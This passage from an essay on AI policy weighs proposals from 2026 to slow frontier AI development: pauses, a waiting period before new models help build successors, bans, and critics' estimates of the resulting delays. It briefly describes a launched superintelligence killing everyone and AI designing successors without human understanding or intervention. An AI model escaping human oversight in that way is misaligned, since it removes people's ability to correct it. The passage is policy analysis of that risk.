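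A reversible step can still do harm. Even if people can end a pause tomorrow, 170,000 people die today, and superintelligence might have saved some of them or some of those who would die later. But deaths from a mistaken pause happen gradually, so survivors can notice the mistake and end the pause. If a launch kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake. This difference supports caution even for someone who cares only about people now alive, as long as delay is likely to produce useful safety research or information.

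### Proposals to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could make AI safe.

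His main concern about speed is that AI could soon design its own successors without people understanding or intervening in the process. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

The waiting period has some of the advantages Bostrom sees in a late pause, because researchers can examine the actual system before it helps build another. It also ends automatically, so it is unlikely to become a ban. Critics mostly object that the waiting period is too short.

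Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that Anthropic's 14-day version of the waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

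Even a delay of 126 days could be worthwhile, although about 21 million people die in that time. In the simplified model, with a 20% launch risk and *g* at 0.25, the delay would reduce the risk to about 18.3%. That would prevent about 130 million deaths on average, counting only the eight billion people alive now. If safety research reduced the risk much more slowly, more people would die during the delay than it would save. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, and a two-year delay would reduce the same 20% risk to about 12%.

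Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. This plan can be reversed if the negotiations fail, which answers part of Bostrom's worry about permanent bans. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how productive safety research is, which Gan's regulator doesn't know.

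Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, calling for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. They propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds it soon. On that assumption, a long halt makes sense even for people alive today, provided people can use the time to make success more likely.

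In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly instead of stopping. He calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of AI would add at most 84 days of delay. Anthropic will not wait longer unless its competitors do too, but Häggström thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

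Tan's model explains why a company might refuse. If its rivals would launch anyway, stopping alone would not remove the danger. But it could still delay the launch until the rivals caught up, which would probably take more than a few weeks. Stopping alone would be a mistake mainly if the rivals were much less careful, and a company in the lead has an obvious interest in believing that they are.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this problem of self-interest, asking whether the industry should regulate itself when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. However, Amodei does want government to be able to block dangerous models, which would take part of the decision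 away from companies like his own.

That requires a law, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Until Congress acts, Anthropic can abandon its 14-day wait whenever it chooses.
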